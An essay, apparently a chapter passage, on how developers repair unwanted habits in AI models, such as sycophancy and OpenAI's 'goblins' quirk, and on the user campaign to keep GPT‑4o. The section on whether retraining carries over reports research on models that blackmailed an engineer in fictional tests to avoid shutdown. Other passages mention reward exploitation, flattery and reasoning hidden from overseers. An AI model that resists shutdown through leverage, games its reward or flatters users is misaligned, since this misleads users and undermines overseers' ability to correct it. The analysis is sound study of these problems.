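That is probably too generous. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also issued a guideline on opioids for chronic pain in 2016, and an interrupted time series can't separate the effects of two changes that happen at the same time. Kene and colleagues give national rates of 22% before the programme and 15% in 2016–17, while their trend lines show Kaiser's rate falling from 21% to about 15% in mid-2017. The rates aren't strictly comparable, but Kaiser's doctors may have done little more than keep up with the national decline.

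The programme didn't make the doctors' prescribing rates more alike either. The highest-prescribing quarter cut back by 3.4 percentage points and the lowest-prescribing quarter by 3.2. Their starting rates, 21.8% and 19.4%, were already unusually close. In Barnett and colleagues' study, high prescribers gave opioids more than three times as often as low prescribers. But the doctors in the programme cut back more for back pain (9.4 points), where there is little evidence that opioids work, than for fractures (6.1 points).

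### Repairs for a model

The times in this table come from OpenAI's two best-documented cases, the April 2025 update and the goblins.

| Repair | Time before users benefit | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Hours | The habit itself, because the weights don't change |
| Rollback | About a day | Faults the earlier version already had |
| Corrected reward signal | Until the next newly trained version, often months | Old outputs the developer reuses, and models already in training |
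| Filtered training data | The same | Examples the filter misses |

A system prompt works best for a habit the developer can describe precisely, as OpenAI could with the creatures. Other companies that build products on the same model write their own system prompts, so changing ChatGPT's prompt doesn't affect their users.

Quick repairs are worth making even when incomplete. Suppose a developer needs 70 days to retrain a model. If a system prompt halves the habit after one day, users' exposure over the 70 days falls to the equivalent of about 36 days at full strength. If the developer instead rolls back after two days to a version with a fifth as much of the habit, exposure falls to the equivalent of about 16 days.

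Developers can also withdraw the feature that causes most of the problem. A chart in OpenAI's account of the goblins shows that GPT‑5.4 Thinking mentioned them less after the company retired the Nerdy personality. But a third of the mentions had come from responses without Nerdy, so retiring it could remove only about two thirds.

Another partial repair is to send risky conversations to a different model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that it was switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to a reasoning model or GPT‑5, regardless of which model the user had picked. This leaves most conversations alone, but it depends on recognising the risky ones. A risky request for help with a resignation letter may look like any other office worker's if the user is calm.

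Only a change in training alters the policy itself. The goblins survived into GPT‑5.5, which shows that the developer also has to check any model already in training. To filter out flattery, the developer needs a judge rather than a word search. Suppose 10% of the training examples are sycophantic, and the judge catches 80% of them but wrongly discards 5% of the rest. About 2.3% of the remaining examples would still be sycophantic, and the discarded ones would include some reassurance that users deserved.

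### Whether retraining carries over

A retrained model may behave well in the cases its developer had in mind and badly elsewhere. Anthropic studied this problem in models that sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional ethical dilemmas to avoid a shutdown, a much worse fault than flattery. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4.

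A first set of about 10,000 examples, in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it, reduced misconduct in the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%.

A very different set of examples, in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, did equally well with a twenty-eighth of the text. Training on these examples also improved results on a separate, broader audit, whereas training on cases like the test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those cases.

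Training on the faulty business plans in a sycophancy test may therefore do little to reduce sycophancy outside that test. Examples that explain why a candid answer serves the user might help more widely, perhaps even when a user asks about a quarrel between sisters. This is a guess, since Kutasov and colleagues tested blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward, so the developer still has to correct the reward.

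Training on documents has given mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training could end up with different values if their developers had first trained them on documents about different specifications.

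OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is less encouraging. Documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in settings like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic tests of chats and agents, whether the documents were about aligned or misaligned AI made no substantial difference. The companies used different models and documents, so both sets of results may be right.

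Anthropic's view had become more cautious by December. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also worries that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If they do, a developer will learn less from reading the model's answers to check whether a repair worked.

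### Copies that a repair doesn't reach

A repair to ChatGPT may not reach other companies' products that run the same model. OpenAI retired GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* said it would remain available through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. Wu adds that four days later OpenAI removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT's latest GPT‑4o, but kept a fixed version from November 2024. A company that builds on a fixed version gets predictable behaviour, but also keeps any bad habits the model has until the company switches to another version.

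Developers of open models can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. They can publish a corrected version, but they can't make anyone install it or delete the old one. If half the remaining users of the faulty version switched to the corrected one every six months, about 6% of the original users would still have the faulty version after two years. The correction then spreads much as it would through a profession. And if people have fine-tuned the faulty version, somebody may have to correct each fine-tuned version separately.

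### The campaign to keep GPT‑4o

Users may also oppose the change. When OpenAI made GPT‑5 the default in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT‑4o without advance notice (Willison, 2025). Sam Altman promised the next day to bring it back for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it again.

OpenAI presented GPT‑5 as a better product and didn't remove GPT‑4o specifically to fix sycophancy. But GPT‑5 was much less sycophantic, so users' reactions give some idea of how people respond when a developer takes away a manner they like. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

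In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts tagged #keep4o from nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Lai also compared posts that complained directly about losing a choice with the rest, to see whether they mentioned users' rights more often. Lai concludes that the forced change helped turn private grievances into a collective protest, but the data can't establish cause, and the posts came from only 381 accounts.

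Wu's larger collection covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT‑4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers. In 28%, the writer saw no equivalent alternative. A language model sorted the posts, so these shares are approximate. They also don't measure how many people were defending sycophancy, because a user who misses a model's warmth may not miss its bad advice.

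OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice of the final retirement and said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT‑4o each day. If that was a share of all users, it understates demand, because most users didn't pay and couldn't choose the model. Roughly one user in twelve paid in late 2026, and at that ratio about 1.2% of those who could choose GPT‑4o did so. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement even though posting peaked around that date and, as Fortune (2026) reported, messages about GPT‑4o flooded the chat during a live podcast with Altman.

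*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If that is right, approval pressure can protect a habit as well as create it. Opposition is also easier to organise when everyone uses the same model. GPT‑4o's users all lost it on the same day, whereas patients whose doctors become stricter one at a time have little reason to find each other. Some users complained for practical reasons rather than out of attachment, because they had built their work around the model and had no time to prepare.

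The August protest also influenced later models. OpenAI says feedback from GPT‑4o's users directly shaped the personality of GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2. Other users then found GPT‑5.1 oddly overfamiliar. Nobody has shown that the feedback caused this, but a developer that weakens a fix to satisfy people who miss the old model could easily bring back some of the behavior it removed.

### Using several vendors

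If repairs are slow or incomplete, it helps if some people never had the habit. A hospital or school can arrange this most simply by dividing its users between vendors. Suppose each vendor's model has a 5% chance of acquiring a habit, with a correlation of 0.4 between them, about what Chen found for errors across providers. With two vendors, the chance that every user gets the habit falls from 5% to 2.2%, but the chance that at least some do rises to 7.8%. Because of the correlation, two vendors are equivalent to only 1.4 independent decision-makers, four are equivalent to 1.8, and no number of vendors would be equivalent to more than 2.5.

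Each vendor also requires another contract and another set of tests. A second vendor is probably worth having mainly as a comparison and a fallback. If one assistant starts to flatter people, staff can see the difference and move its users to the other while the vendor works on a fix.

### Randomising among acceptable answers

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have argued for adding randomness to algorithmic decisions such as hiring, so that one arbitrary mistake doesn't shut the same person out everywhere. An assistant could similarly choose at random between answers that are all acceptable. In a clinical dilemma that split doctors 18–7, it could recommend the majority's option 72% of the time and the minority's option 28% of the time.

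If both options really are acceptable, this costs nothing in quality. But suppose the first option is right for 72% of patients and the model can't tell which ones. It would be right 72% of the time if it always recommended that option, and only

0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 60%

of the time if it randomised. Two patients with the same condition would also get different advice for no medical reason. A better answer in many such cases may be to explain both options and ask what matters most to the patient.

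A user can also keep asking. Someone who wants the less common recommendation has an 81% chance of getting it within five independent tries.

### Training models to differ

In *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold studied whether a developer with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. If a model fails a given person with probability q, k models trained on separate data all fail that person with probability qᵏ. When q is 10%, three models trained on separate data all fail that person 0.1% of the time, while three trained on the same data might all fail up to 10% of the time.

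Whether retraining can correct an error depends on where the error comes from. Some errors result from random choices the algorithm makes during training, so a second run with new random choices might produce the correct result for the same person. Others come from unrepresentative data, which affects every run.

Cohen and colleagues prove that training repeatedly on the same data helps if the learning method is replicable. A replicable method almost always produces the same model from a different sample of data if the developer keeps the same random choices. The sample therefore has little influence on the result, so most of the error depends on the random choices. The developer can draw new random choices for each model, and the chance that all the models fail shrinks exponentially as their number grows.

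But retraining cannot supply missing data. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that every bank should lend to, and the banks share 1,000 training records. There is a 37% chance that no record comes from that group, and then all the banks may reject its members. With 5,000 records, the chance is 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed to reduce the chance of joint failure to γ grows in proportion to log(1/γ).

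These results are for yes-or-no classifiers and may not apply unchanged to language models. The proofs also rely on correct labels. If the labels are thumbs-up clicks from people who enjoyed a flattering answer, all the models will learn from the same wrong labels, however carefully the developer makes them differ.

### Offering several personalities

Personalities are the easiest kind of variety to add, because a developer can create one with a system prompt. OpenAI offered them partly in response to GPT‑4o's users, who could now choose a friendly style or adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm. This may satisfy people who miss the old tone without bringing back the bad advice.

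But a habit can spread from one personality to the others, as the goblins did, through what The Decoder calls a feedback loop. A developer could check for this by asking every personality for the same advice. The wording should differ, but if the friendly personality is more likely to approve of the same business plan, the developer is letting users choose flattery.

### What variety costs

Variety can preserve bad practice. Suppose one of three equally popular models gives harmful advice 1% of the time and the other two do so 5% of the time. Moving everyone to the best model would lower the average rate from 3.7% to 1%, a reduction of nearly three quarters. In Shandong, the patients of the village doctor who prescribed the most antibiotics gained nothing from the more careful doctors nearby. Once a developer has good evidence that one answer is better, keeping the worse one for the sake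 of variety is hard to justify outside a short, monitored trial.

Free choice can also shift users toward flattering assistants. Suppose half of all users start with a candid assistant and half with a flattering one. If 10% of the candid assistant's users switch each month and 5% of the flattering one's users switch the other way, the flattering assistant will eventually have two thirds of the market. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a net shift toward the flattering assistant is more likely than the reverse.

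Random assignment avoids this. A hospital that randomly assigns each staff member to one of two assistants keeps the mix stable and can compare what happens to the two groups later. A developer can do the same with a holdback group.

### After finding a habit

For a developer that has just found such a habit, a reasonable order of action is:

1. Limit the damage the same day if people may be at serious risk. Change the system prompt, or roll back if the earlier version does better on the same prompts.
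2. Save the faulty version, its training records and the conversations that revealed the problem. Find out which products, personalities and API versions share it.
3. Tell users and companies that build on the model what went wrong. A repair changes the next answer, but somebody may already be acting on the last one.
4. Compare the reward scores of outputs with and without the habit. Correct any signal that favours it, and check the models already in training.
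5. Retrain on varied examples that explain why the better answer is better. Keep one set of test cases entirely out of training, and include cases where agreement is right, so that the model doesn't become needlessly harsh.
6. Release the repaired version to randomly chosen users first and measure harm directly. Expect some of them to prefer the old one. If they do, find out what they miss before deciding how much of it to restore.
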